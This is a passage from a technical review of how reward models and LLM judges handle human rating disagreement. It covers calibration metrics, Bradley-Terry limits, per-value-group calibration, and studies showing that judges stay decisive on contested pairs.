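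The argument is valid, but its first premise excludes items on which the dissenters are mistaken. If everyone prefers response A but each person accidentally marks the wrong one 10% of the time, A will get about 90% of the votes, and a classifier that matches that share will have learned the raters' errors. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that inherent disagreement is hard to separate from noise, and that a single vote distribution can combine subpopulations and represent none of them.

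Tao and colleagues reply that researchers can keep ECE and change the label. They draw a label at random from the annotators' votes on each item, compute the ECE, and average it over 100 draws. With a large enough test set, a classifier that predicts the vote shares exactly then has an ECE close to zero. This answers Baan and colleagues' objection to using majority labels, an objection narrower than their article's title suggests.

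A low expected calibration error (ECE) against individual votes does not remove the need to look at individual items. For example, a model might give the first response a probability of 0.60 on every pair when the true vote share is 90% on half the pairs and 30% on the rest. The average share is 60%, so the ECE is zero, yet every prediction is off by 0.30. Tao and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score against each item's own vote distribution, which reflects these errors.

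### Scarce data and lasting disagreement

A prediction near 50% can mean that raters are evenly split, or that the model has seen too little data to tell which response they prefer. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it remains however much data they collect, and the second epistemic. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) observe that some researchers treat a predicted probability as the chance that the model's answer is right, while others treat the same number as the share of people who would give that answer.

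Collecting more votes reduces uncertainty about the vote share but not about the next person's choice. If six of ten people choose the river, the estimated vote share has a standard error of about 0.15. If 600 of 1,000 do, the standard error falls to about 0.015, but the estimated share is still 60%.

A Bradley-Terry model outputs one probability for each pair, which cannot show both how the raters split and how reliable that estimate is. Baan, Fernández and colleagues recommend using the predicted probabilities to represent variation among people, and estimating the model's reliability by other means. One option is to train a separate model to predict errors. Another is to train several models on the task and compare their predictions. If all of them predict 0.50, the raters are probably split, but if the predictions range from 0.10 to 0.90, the data are probably too scarce.

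Whether disagreement is irreducible depends on the information the model is given. More votes from unidentified raters leave the 60–40 split in place, but if people have stable preferences, information about who is choosing could move the prediction from 0.60 to nearly 1 or 0.

### Calibrating by value group

In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) use this idea to seek calibration within groups that share a set of values. They form the groups by clustering the reasons that accompany the judgements, matching judgements to an existing list of values, or using the raters' demographics. The groups usually consist of judgements rather than people, so one person's judgements can fall into different groups.

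For preference data, their model calculates a score that depends on both the text and the value group. It then divides the difference between two texts' scores by a temperature learned for that group and applies the logistic function. Groups can therefore differ both in which text they prefer and in how decisive their preferences are.

Parappan and Henao tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, using seven value classes such as "Justice & Rights". For each class, they fitted a line to observed frequencies plotted against predicted probabilities. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 indicates overconfidence. Their method had an average slope of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.06 across classes, compared with 1.13 and 0.15 for a model trained on majority labels. Its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 64% compared with 61%.

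An earlier project assigned these value classes to the preference pairs, not to the raters. The result is therefore evidence of calibration across kinds of comparison, but not across groups of raters who disagree about the same comparison.

DICES-990 contains 990 chatbot conversations with about 60 safety ratings each. It is closer to the problem of the two metaphors because it includes the raters' demographics. AUROC was 0.76 with demographic groups and 0.68 with random groups, so demographics appear to give some information about how people judge.

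Another of Parappan and Henao's results is weaker than it looks. They report that grouping the DICES-990 raters by gender removed 2% of the disagreement within conversations, while grouping them by gender, ethnicity, age, country and education together removed 51%. Those five characteristics allow up to 120 combinations, twice the number of raters per conversation, so many groups must contain only one rater and therefore no disagreement. Dividing raters at random into that many groups would also appear to remove a good deal of disagreement.

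Using the model requires specifying which value group applies. Parappan and Henao suggest that users could explain their reasons, pick values from a list or, where ethically acceptable, provide demographic details. Some of their tests derived the group from the reason given for the same judgement that the model had to predict, and such a reason can reveal much of the answer. A new user can name general values but can't explain a choice between two responses before seeing them.

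### How many raters a vote share needs

If n raters vote independently and the true vote share is p, the standard error of the observed share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The table applies this to a true share of 60% for the river. The third column gives the average error a perfect prediction of 0.60 would appear to have when compared with the panel's observed share.

| Raters per pair | Standard error | Apparent error of a perfect prediction | Chance that the panel's majority prefers the weaver |
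|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 32% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 15% |

Three raters can't produce a 60% share, since the only possible results are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. The small panels in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied therefore give only a rough idea of how contested any one pair is. If the true share is 60%, the 95% margin of error with 25 raters is still about 19 percentage points either way. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points takes about 96 raters.

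Checking calibration over many pairs takes fewer raters per pair, because individual errors average out. One vote on each of 100 pairs estimates the overall 60% rate with a standard error of 0.05, which is easily enough to tell model A from model B. Simple corrections also need few labels per item. On a set of ambiguous images with about 51 labels each, Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature using one randomly drawn label per image. The ECE against individual labels was 1.53%, compared with 1.51% using all the labels and 4.29% using majority labels.

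Li and colleagues compared two ways of dividing 50,000 labels when training an LLM judge: ten labels for each of 5,000 pairs, or one label for each of 50,000 pairs. The judge trained on single labels predicted vote shares better. With one of the two language models they tested, its mean squared error was 0.076, compared with 0.097 for the judge trained on ten labels per pair. The two judges were also trained with different methods, so the difference may not be due only to how the labels were divided. The labels came from another language model playing randomly chosen personas, so the result may not carry over to human raters.

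Learning which items people disagree about takes more labels per item than learning to match the vote distribution. Kohli trained models on votes from 3 to 100 people per item and measured how much of the improvement over majority labels was achieved with each number of people. Three people gave 81% of the improvement in matching the vote distribution, but only 51% of the improvement in identifying the items people disagreed about. With 20 people, the figures were 94% and 89%. The task had three possible labels, and chatbot preferences could require a different number of people.

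## How reward models score contested responses

A reward model that reflected people's votes would score one response far above the other when raters agree and only slightly above it when they split. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary reward models and found that the size of this gap barely indicates whether people disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected far more ratings per response and concluded that models match human judgement less well where raters disagree. But much of the drop they measured would also appear with a model that was equally accurate everywhere.

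### Leads on agreed, tied and diverging pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each dataset, they trained one model on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label, treating each label as a separate training example. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs per dataset.

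They grouped these pairs by how the annotators voted. On agreed pairs, no annotator preferred the response that the majority rejected. On tied pairs, most annotators called the responses equally good. Diverging pairs are those defined earlier, and substantially diverging pairs are the subset with significant preferences for each response.

For each pair, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the response it scored higher. This probability can't fall below 0.5, so random errors in the scores raise the average even on perfect ties. If the score gaps were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average would be 0.68.

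They also used the gap as a detector, treating a smaller gap as a sign that a pair was substantially diverging. The last column of the table gives this detector's AUROC; random guessing would score 0.5. Skywork-27B is a publicly available Bradley-Terry reward model with 27 billion parameters. Its training data included part of HelpSteer2, so the researchers tested it only on MultiPref.

| Bradley-Terry model | Test data | Average on agreed pairs | Average on tied pairs | AUROC |
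|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.458 |
| All labels | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.438 |
| Majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.482 |
| All labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.489 |
| Skywork-27B | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.494 |

The models were less confident on ties than on agreed pairs, as they should be. Zhang and colleagues report that the models were about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed pairs, whichever labels they were trained on. Every AUROC is slightly below 0.5, so if anything, diverging pairs tended to have larger score gaps.

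Most of the differences from 0.5 are too small to interpret. If the held-out pairs resemble the full datasets, only about 55 of the 500 MultiPref pairs and 75 of the HelpSteer2 pairs are substantially diverging, which gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. The exception is Nemotron-70B, a larger reward model from NVIDIA. Its AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref is more than two standard errors below chance, so it may really be more decisive on pairs that divide people.

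For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict the 1-to-5 ratings directly. The version trained on merged ratings had an average gap of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on all diverging pairs, 1.34 on substantially diverging pairs and 0.86 on ties. The gap was smaller when annotators disagreed, so Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the similarity when they call the gaps on diverging pairs "akin" to those on agreed pairs. But the difference in averages did not help identify individual diverging pairs, since the AUROC was still only 0.488.

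### Why keeping every label did not help

Training on all labels should in principle teach a model the vote shares, but on MultiPref it lowered the model's confidence by about the same factor everywhere. The averages in the table, converted back to score gaps, fall by roughly half on both agreed and tied pairs. This resembles temperature scaling with T = 2, so it is unsurprising that the AUROC hardly moved. The model also became underconfident on agreed pairs, giving the better response only a 67% chance on average when no annotator had preferred the other one.

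These datasets have three to five votes per pair. More votes would probably help a model learn which pairs are contested, as they did in Kohli's experiments.

A single score per response can't represent some voting patterns, even with unlimited votes. Suppose a prompt has four answers: a clear long one, a muddled long one, a clear short one and a muddled short one. When two answers have the same length, 95% of raters prefer the clear one. When the lengths differ, 60% of raters always pick the longer answer and 40% always pick the shorter one. The last column shows the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model when all six pairs get the same number of votes.

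| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Clear long vs muddled long | 95% | 73% |
| Clear short vs muddled short | 95% | 73% |
| Clear long vs clear short | 60% | 61% |
| Muddled long vs muddled short | 60% | 61% |
| Clear long vs muddled short | 60% | 81% |
| Muddled long vs clear short | 60% | 37% |

The model is more confident about the clear long answer against the muddled short one, a contested pair, than about either of the agreed pairs. More data can't correct this, because the score gap between those two answers has to equal the gap for length plus the gap for clarity. A large lead for clarity therefore carries over into comparisons where most raters choose by length. Majority labels would make the predictions worse. They rank the four answers consistently, so the model can become nearly certain about all six pairs.

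Real raters are not this rigid, but the example fits Zhang and colleagues' reading of diverging pairs, in which length was the most common cause of disagreement. The example may also help explain why some AUROCs fall below 0.5. Two responses that differ greatly in length or format are likely to divide people and to get very different scores from a model that rewards those features on average. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

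A reward gap close to zero can mean that raters are indifferent or that they are divided. Raters might find two metaphors for time, a river and a weaver, equally good, or half might love the river and hate the weaver while the other half feel the opposite. In both cases the vote is even and the correct Bradley-Terry gap is zero. A developer who used small gaps to find divisive pairs would therefore also collect many pairs that nobody feels strongly about.

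In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They fitted Bradley-Terry models either to the vote share on each pair or to the majority label, and confirmed that fitting to vote shares produces smaller gaps. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark where each pair has a designated better response, and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

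The table gives Brier scores for models with 3 billion parameters. Lower is better, and a model that answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Vote shares | 0.209 | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 0.194 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Vote shares | 0.169 | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 0.178 | 0.285 |

On PPE-P, three of the four models scored worse than a constant prediction of 50%, and training on majority labels worsened the score with both training sets. On RewardBench, the MultiPref model was more accurate when trained on majority labels (75.9%, compared with 71.7%). Confident predictions are penalised less when every pair has a designated answer. Fang and colleagues' results support keeping the votes for predicting people's choices, but neither benchmark separates out contested pairs, so the results do not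 show whether the models can recognise them.

### Infinity-Chat's 25 ratings per response

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, tests how well models judge chatbots' answers to open-ended requests. The prompts come from Infinity-Chat, a dataset the researchers built from requests that people had sent to chatbots. They took 50 prompts with 15 responses each and collected 25 ratings of every response on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. They also had 25 people compare each of ten pairs of responses per prompt, for 12,500 comparisons. Most of the 2,296 participants were from the United States, Britain and Canada.

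They compared the average human rating of each response with scores from three kinds of model:

- 56 language models, scored by perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds the words of a response. Lower perplexity counted as a better score.
- Six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, including Skywork-27B and Nemotron-70B.
- Four LLM judges, namely GPT-4o and an open model called Prometheus, each with two sets of instructions. One asked for overall quality and the other for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

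For the pairs, they compared the difference between two model scores with the average human preference.

The main results are correlations on all responses, on responses of similar quality, and on responses that raters disagreed about. The text of *Artificial Hivemind* calls them Pearson correlations, which measure how closely points follow a straight line, but the captions call them Spearman correlations, which compare only rankings. The difference doesn't matter much here, because both fall when the quantities being compared are noisy or nearly equal.

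The table's averages for each kind of model come from the appendix, where Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of selecting the responses. Entropy is highest when ratings are spread evenly over all the available scores.

| Responses included | Language models | Reward models | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Most similar 40%, selected within each prompt | 0.341 | 0.300 | 0.226 |
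| Most similar 40%, selected across all prompts | 0.149 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| 90 most disputed, by entropy | 0.045 | 0.228 | 0.254 |
| 90 most disputed, by share of raters outside the majority | 0.177 | 0.377 | 0.277 |

The six reward models had an average correlation of 0.20 over all 500 pairs and 0.09 over the 60% that raters most often called similar. When GPT-4o was asked about overall quality, its correlation fell less on the similar pairs, from 0.239 to 0.179, but it fell to 0.032 on the 65% of pairs with the most disagreement.

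Jiang and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of model are less well calibrated to human ratings on responses that divide people despite having similar overall quality, and that this finding is consistent across ways of selecting responses. For reward models, their table contradicts this. When they measured disagreement by the share of raters outside the majority, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.330 to 0.377, and it was 0.378 on the 30 most disputed responses. When they used entropy, it was close to zero on the 30 most disputed. A correlation based on only 30 responses has a standard error of about 0.19, so neither of the 30-response figures deserves much weight.

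### How far a correlation falls by itself

Correlation with an average rating, like the other ranking measures, does not measure calibration. A model could be badly overconfident and still have a high correlation, or predict every vote share to within a few points and have a low one.

A low correlation on responses of similar quality isn't necessarily a fault either. Jiang and colleagues reason that if people rate two responses equally highly on average, a reward model should score them about equally. If all the responses in a set have the same true average, the ideal model gives them all the same score, so its scores can't correlate with the ratings. Any differences between the observed averages come from the choice of raters, which no model could predict.

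In less extreme cases, one can calculate the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true average ratings across responses, s the standard deviation of individual raters' scores for one response, and n the number of raters. The average of n ratings then has a random error with variance s²/n. A model that outputs the true averages has an expected correlation with the observed averages of

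τ / √(τ² + s²/n)

With 25 raters, a spread of 0.5 between the responses' true averages and a spread of 1.0 between raters, the highest possible correlation is 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.93. If the responses are more similar and more disputed, with a spread of 0.2 between their true averages and 1.3 between raters, the limit falls to 0.2 / √(0.04 + 0.0676), or 0.61. The correlation for a model that predicts the true averages perfectly would therefore be about a third lower on the second set.

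An imperfect model's correlation drops more. Suppose its score equals the true average plus a random error that is equally large for all responses. To get a correlation of 0.33 on the first set, the error needs a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The same error would give a correlation of 0.09 on the second set. The reward models' reported correlation fell from 0.330 to 0.096 when the researchers selected similar responses across all prompts. The close match is a coincidence because the spreads in the example are invented, but the example shows that correlation can drop this much even if a model is no worse at judging similar responses.

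The appendix contains some evidence that this is what happened. When similar responses were selected within each prompt, the reward models' correlation fell only to 0.300. This method keeps the differences between prompts, so the averages in the selected set are still widely spread if people liked the responses to some prompts more than others. Selecting across all prompts removes most of that spread, and the correlation then fell much further.

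Selecting by disagreement has a similar effect. Ratings spread evenly over all five scores average exactly 3, so the responses with the highest entropy tend to have averages near the middle of the scale. Their averages are also noisier, because individual ratings vary more. For pairs, disagreement is highest when the votes are evenly split, which again leaves little difference in average preference for a model to predict.

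### What remains of the finding

The low correlations on the full set are harder to attribute to noise in the ratings. With 25 raters whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, noise alone would limit a perfect model to a correlation of 0.33 only if the true averages had a standard deviation of about 0.09 points on a five-point scale. The reward models probably predict people's average opinion of these responses poorly.

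The test across 50 prompts may still have been unfair to the reward models. Bradley-Terry training sets only the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt, so the general level of the scores can differ arbitrarily between prompts, which can lower the correlation. The pairwise test avoids this problem because both responses answer the same prompt, but the reward models' average correlation there was even lower, at 0.20.

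The instructions told raters that a word limit had cut off some responses and asked them to judge the text they could see. A reward model gets no such instruction and may give a lower score to an unfinished answer. This might be one reason perplexity, which is not designed to measure quality, did better than the reward models on pairs, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.46 depending on the language model.

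To find out whether models get worse where people disagree, researchers would first need to estimate how predictable the human averages are. They could randomly split each response's 25 raters into two panels and correlate the panels' averages, separately for disputed and undisputed responses. If this correlation also drops sharply on disputed responses, noise in the human averages explains at least part of the models' decline.

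An imperfect model's correlation also falls when the true averages lie close together, so correcting for noise is not enough. In the example above, removing all rater noise would still leave a drop from 0.36 to 0.15. Researchers would also need a comparison set of undisputed responses with the same spread of average ratings as the disputed ones, ideally from the same prompts. If the correlation were still lower on the disputed set after both corrections, disagreement itself would be the likely cause.

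Calibration needs a different test, and Infinity-Chat already has suitable data for it. Researchers could convert each Bradley-Terry model's score gaps into probabilities and compare them with the vote shares on the 500 pairs. They would first have to decide how to count raters who called a pair similar. The comparison would easily reveal a model that predicted 90% on pairs where raters split 60–40.

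### Newer and larger models

Larger reward models did not perform better in either study. Nemotron-70B had the lowest AUROC of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and the lowest correlation with average ratings in Infinity-Chat, at 0.084. The smallest of the six models in Infinity-Chat, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the highest correlation, at 0.462, and also scored highest on pairs, at 0.404. The models differ in training data and methods as well as size, so neither study isolates the effect of size. A fair test would train models of several sizes on the same votes and compare how well they identify contested pairs.

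Later reward models may be more accurate, and greater capacity could help them estimate each score. But those that output a single score would still have the limit shown in the example of the four answers, because the difference between two responses' scores would have to express both which response people prefer and how much they disagree.

Models that predict a distribution of scores do not have this restriction. Wang and colleagues tested a diffusion reward model, which generates a range of possible scores for each response, on repeated helpfulness ratings. Its predictions had several peaks for 63.2% of responses with both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. The text of a response therefore contains some information about whether people will disagree over it.

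## How LLM judges handle contested responses

An LLM judge writes text instead of outputting a number like a reward model, so developers have to extract a verdict from the text. They give the judge a user's request, one or two responses, and instructions such as "rate the response from 1 to 9". The judge generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, so when it reaches the score, it assigns some probability to "7", some to "8" and so on. Developers can take the most probable score, draw one at random according to these probabilities, or average the scores weighted by them. When the judge compares two responses, developers often run it twice and swap the order the second time, because the order can change the verdict.

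Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that averaging an LLM judge's possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most probable verdict in 92 of 120 tests. In one test, GPT-4o's most probable scores for the two responses were equal in 17% of pairs. In those pairs, the better response had the higher average score 72% of the time.

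An LLM judge's probabilities look like vote shares, but they may not match how people would vote. Suppose a judge assigns 60% to the river metaphor and 40% to the weaver. At a sampling temperature of 1, it picks the river in 60% of samples. Developers can lower this temperature, which works like T in temperature scaling. At 0, the judge picks the river in every sample, even though readers' opinions haven't changed.

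Verdicts can also vary because the judge is unreliable. A judge that can't follow a proof might call it valid in half its samples even if every mathematician would reject it. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges' scores were inconsistent across repeated runs, and almost arbitrary in the worst case. The rating scale can also affect the scores. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036 and each adjacent number only 0.002, which produces many peaks that have nothing to do with disagreement between groups of raters.

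Asking an LLM judge to explain its choice before giving a verdict usually narrows the spread of the verdict. When GPT-4o picked the better of two responses from the MT-Bench dataset, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.114 without an explanation and 0.012 with one. Once the judge has argued for one response, choosing that response is almost the only verdict that fits the text. A different explanation might have led to the other response, but that can't be seen from a single run.

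### Judge spread and human spread

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether the spread of an LLM judge's verdicts tracks disagreement among people. They used 961 MT-Bench comparisons that several people had judged, and correlated the standard deviation of the human verdicts with that of the judge's verdicts. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the prompt. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it was between 0.14 and 0.24 when the model scored the responses, and about zero when it picked a winner instead.

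The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because these comparisons averaged only about 2.6 human verdicts each, too few to measure disagreement well. Even so, such low correlations make a judge's spread a poor way to find contested comparisons.

On 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses, the spread of GPT-4o's scores had a correlation with disagreement among human raters of 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness. Raters often split over correctness because some of them miss an error, so the judge's spread may partly reflect how hard errors are to spot. Polling several different judges may not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) warns that correlated errors undermine such panels.

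### Naming a winner when people split

Zhang and colleagues looked only at the final verdict and counted how often a judge named a winner instead of calling a tie. They used the judging instructions from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, and the same categories of pairs as in their reward model tests.

| Human votes | Winner named, MultiPref | Winner named, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed pairs | 73.1% | 64.6% |
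| Tied pairs | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All diverging pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Substantially diverging pairs | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named fewer winners when most annotators had called a tie, so it was less decisive when the responses were similar in quality. But when annotators had strong and opposite preferences, it was as decisive as when they agreed. The MultiPref test set probably had about 195 of these diverging pairs, so the 73.8% figure for these pairs has a margin of error of about six points. A sample of that size could miss a small drop in decisiveness, but not one as large as the drop on ties.

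Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a tie wherever preferences are likely to diverge. Whether it should depends on what the judge is calibrated to predict. A judge that predicts the winner of a vote should pick the response that 60% of readers prefer. But benchmarks often count every win equally, so a chatbot gets full credit for a response that 40% of readers like less.

### The penalty for a consistent policy

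Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges tend to favor the same kinds of response on contested pairs, so their errors do not average out over a large benchmark as random errors would. They examined diverging MultiPref pairs whose prompts came from an Anthropic dataset of potentially harmful requests. When one response complied and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time, lost 18% and tied 13%. When both refused, responses that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that plainly said the model could not comply won 22%.

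These rates would not indicate bias if annotators had favoured the same responses about as often, so they are best compared with the human votes on the same pairs. They show that the judge favours one style of refusal over another where annotators disagreed.

When a request is ambiguous, a chatbot can ask what the user means or answer several interpretations at once. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM judge score both kinds of response out of 10. Answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, compared with 6.94 for clarifying questions.

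When users disagree about how a chatbot should handle ambiguous prompts, a judge that always favours one policy hurts a chatbot whose developer has consistently chosen the other. Suppose two chatbots are equally good on 90% of a benchmark's prompts, and the other 10% are ambiguous. On those, one chatbot always asks for clarification and the other always answers, and users are evenly split over which they prefer. Each chatbot should win half the comparisons. If the judge always favours answering, the chatbot that asks wins only 45%. Its developer could raise the score by abandoning the policy, but users as a whole would be no better off.

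### Removing divisive prompts from benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues propose that benchmarks of general ability should include only prompts on which people largely agree. To find prompts on which people disagree, they used a reward model that predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5. They multiplied the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5, and averaged the result over responses from five leading chatbots. A high average means the model gives substantial probability to both the lowest and highest ratings.

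They applied this method to WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, and read the 50 prompts with the highest values. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge favoured the complying response every time. Another eight involved ambiguous requests. In six of these, a chatbot asked for clarification, and that response lost in five.

Removing such prompts stops an ability score from also measuring whether a chatbot agrees with the judge about when to refuse. The objection is that these prompts often matter most. A benchmark without them can't show that a chatbot refuses too much, or that it complies with requests many people consider dangerous. Removing them also doesn't change training, so if developers use the same judge to supply rewards, the judge will still push the chatbot towards compliance.

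The objection is a strong reason not to delete the prompts, but a weaker reason not to move them to a separate test. In that test, developers could check whether a chatbot follows its stated policy, or compare the judge's verdicts with the human vote shares. They would still have to check the selected prompts by hand, since at least 21 of the 50 WildBench prompts involved neither of the two problems. Some of those 21 or more may divide people for other reasons, such as style, and others may not divide people at all.

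### Accuracy at different levels of agreement

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) measured how LLM judges' accuracy varies with human agreement. Its dataset, UPHELD, contains conversations by professional writers. At each turn, a language model wrote an alternative continuation, and five people rated how closely it matched the writer's version in content and style, and whether it was reasonable. All five agreed on about 25% of the items.

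The researchers compared judges' ratings with the most common human rating. The "annotators" column below presumably gives the average share of people who chose that rating.

| Human agreement | Annotators | Judge, 1-to-5 scale | Judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| Three or four of five | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Both judges matched the winning rating less often when people disagreed. Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of an item's difficulty. But part of the drop is unavoidable, as with the Infinity-Chat correlations. A judge that drew its ratings at random from the human ones would match the winning rating as often as the annotators do. The judge using the 1-to-5 scale fell further below that standard on the unanimous items (37 points) than on the most disputed ones (13 points).

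A judge can predict a vote better than a typical voter. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge comparing persuasive arguments matched the majority in 72% of comparisons, although two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. Its choices also had a correlation of 0.493 with the share of people who preferred each argument, but picking the popular side helps forecast only the winner, not the margin.

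Giving judges an explicit way to express doubt may help. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answering questions about court opinions could choose "hard to say". The models were less certain on questions where three human annotators agreed less. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' test could call a tie, but a tie suggests that the responses are equal in quality, not that the judge is unsure.

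### When one rater accepts several ratings

Developers usually choose a judge by checking how often it agrees with human ratings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this check can select the wrong judge when a single rater finds more than one rating defensible, which they call rating indeterminacy. For example, a rater might consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for a comment, much as the Malaysian participants accepted several responses to one prompt.

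Suppose people rate both "toxic" and "not toxic" as defensible labels for a set of comments, but choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. Judge A also rates both labels as defensible, but picks "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge B rates only "not toxic" as defensible. On forced choices, B matches people every time and A never does. But a moderator who wants to remove any comment that could reasonably be considered toxic should use A, because B would miss all of these comments.

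Forced choices do not contain enough information to correct the error. If 30% of raters pick "toxic" and 70% pick "not toxic", perhaps nobody would accept both labels. Or perhaps 30% of the second group would also accept "toxic", so 51% of all raters find that label defensible. A platform that removes comments when at least half of raters find "toxic" defensible would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the options and instructions must cover every set of ratings people might accept for forced choices to reveal which sets they do accept. A "maybe" option, for example, could cover comments that fit both labels.

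Across 11 rating tasks, judges selected by standard checks performed up to 31% worse than those selected using all the ratings people would accept. In the toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first of eight judges when all acceptable ratings counted, but seventh on forced choices. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on forced choices, but its decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with people's.

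The researchers partly simulated the human data in this comparison because they had people's forced choices but not the full sets of ratings each person would accept. They tried a range of assumptions based on how LLM judges behaved, so their results show how badly the usual check can fail, but not how often it does. When few raters would have accepted a second label, comparing the judge's distribution of answers with the human votes worked almost as well as the researchers' own method.

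Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. For existing datasets, they suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small subset, and 100 items were enough in their tests.

### Asking for the vote share

A developer could also ask the judge what percentage of readers would prefer the river. The judge might answer 60% in every sample. Its answers would have no spread, but they would still describe the human disagreement correctly.

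*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared asking a model for the share of raters who would choose each label with asking it ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers. The five datasets covered hate speech, emotions and HelpSteer2's helpfulness judgements. On items where people disagreed strongly, asking for the share came closer to the human votes in 98.3% of the settings tested. It was better at predicting the majority label in only 28.3%. These percentages count how often asking for the share beat the other method and don't measure how accurate either method was.

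Ordinary chat models usually predicted vote shares better when they reasoned step by step first. This is consistent with the narrowing that Wang, Zhang and Choi observed, because an explanation that weighs both sides can support an estimate of 60% as easily as a single verdict. But models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which were trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, beat comparable chat models in only 18% of settings on the most disputed items. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer may be the cause. Newer reasoning models could behave differently.

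Adding five labelled examples to the instructions did not improve the predicted vote shares in any HelpSteer2 setting, though it often helped with hate speech. The examples came from other items, so they may have revealed little about why people would disagree on the item being judged.

### Showing judges human annotations

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges assess new responses to a prompt using human annotations of two earlier responses. They studied AI agents that may reveal private details when they send messages or take other actions for a user. For each prompt, at least two people compared the two earlier responses, marked whether each leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, and explained why. The judges were told to treat these annotations as guidance rather than as the truth.

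Four judges agreed with one another much more when they had the notes. Their average kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions. But judges that read the same notes could converge even if the notes were wrong, so agreement with an independent standard is better evidence of accuracy. For that standard, the researchers carefully labelled 60 responses themselves. On leaks, the judges' average kappa with these labels was 0.45 without notes and 0.54 when they saw notes on the other response to the same prompt. The annotators' majority label reached 0.62. With only 60 responses, each judge's kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the gain from the notes is uncertain.

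Tamber and colleagues also trained models using rewards from a judge with access to the notes. For one small model, the share of responses with neither a leak nor an omission rose from 19.1% to 32.6%. It rose to 26.1% when the reward came from a model that was trained on the annotations but couldn't see them while scoring. Other judges with access to the notes measured these gains, giving each response a single verdict on leaks. A response in which two of five annotators saw a leak could therefore receive the same verdict as one in which none did.

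## How one score combines opposing tastes

When 60% of raters prefer the river metaphor to the weaver, a reward model fitted to every vote scores the river 0.405 higher, which correctly reflects the vote on this pair. The gap is wrong if developers merge the votes before fitting, or if the same scores must also account for comparisons with other responses.

### Merged labels inflate the lead

Take many prompts like the one about time, each with the same 60–40 split and its own panel of three randomly drawn raters. The probability that a panel's majority picks the river is

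0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

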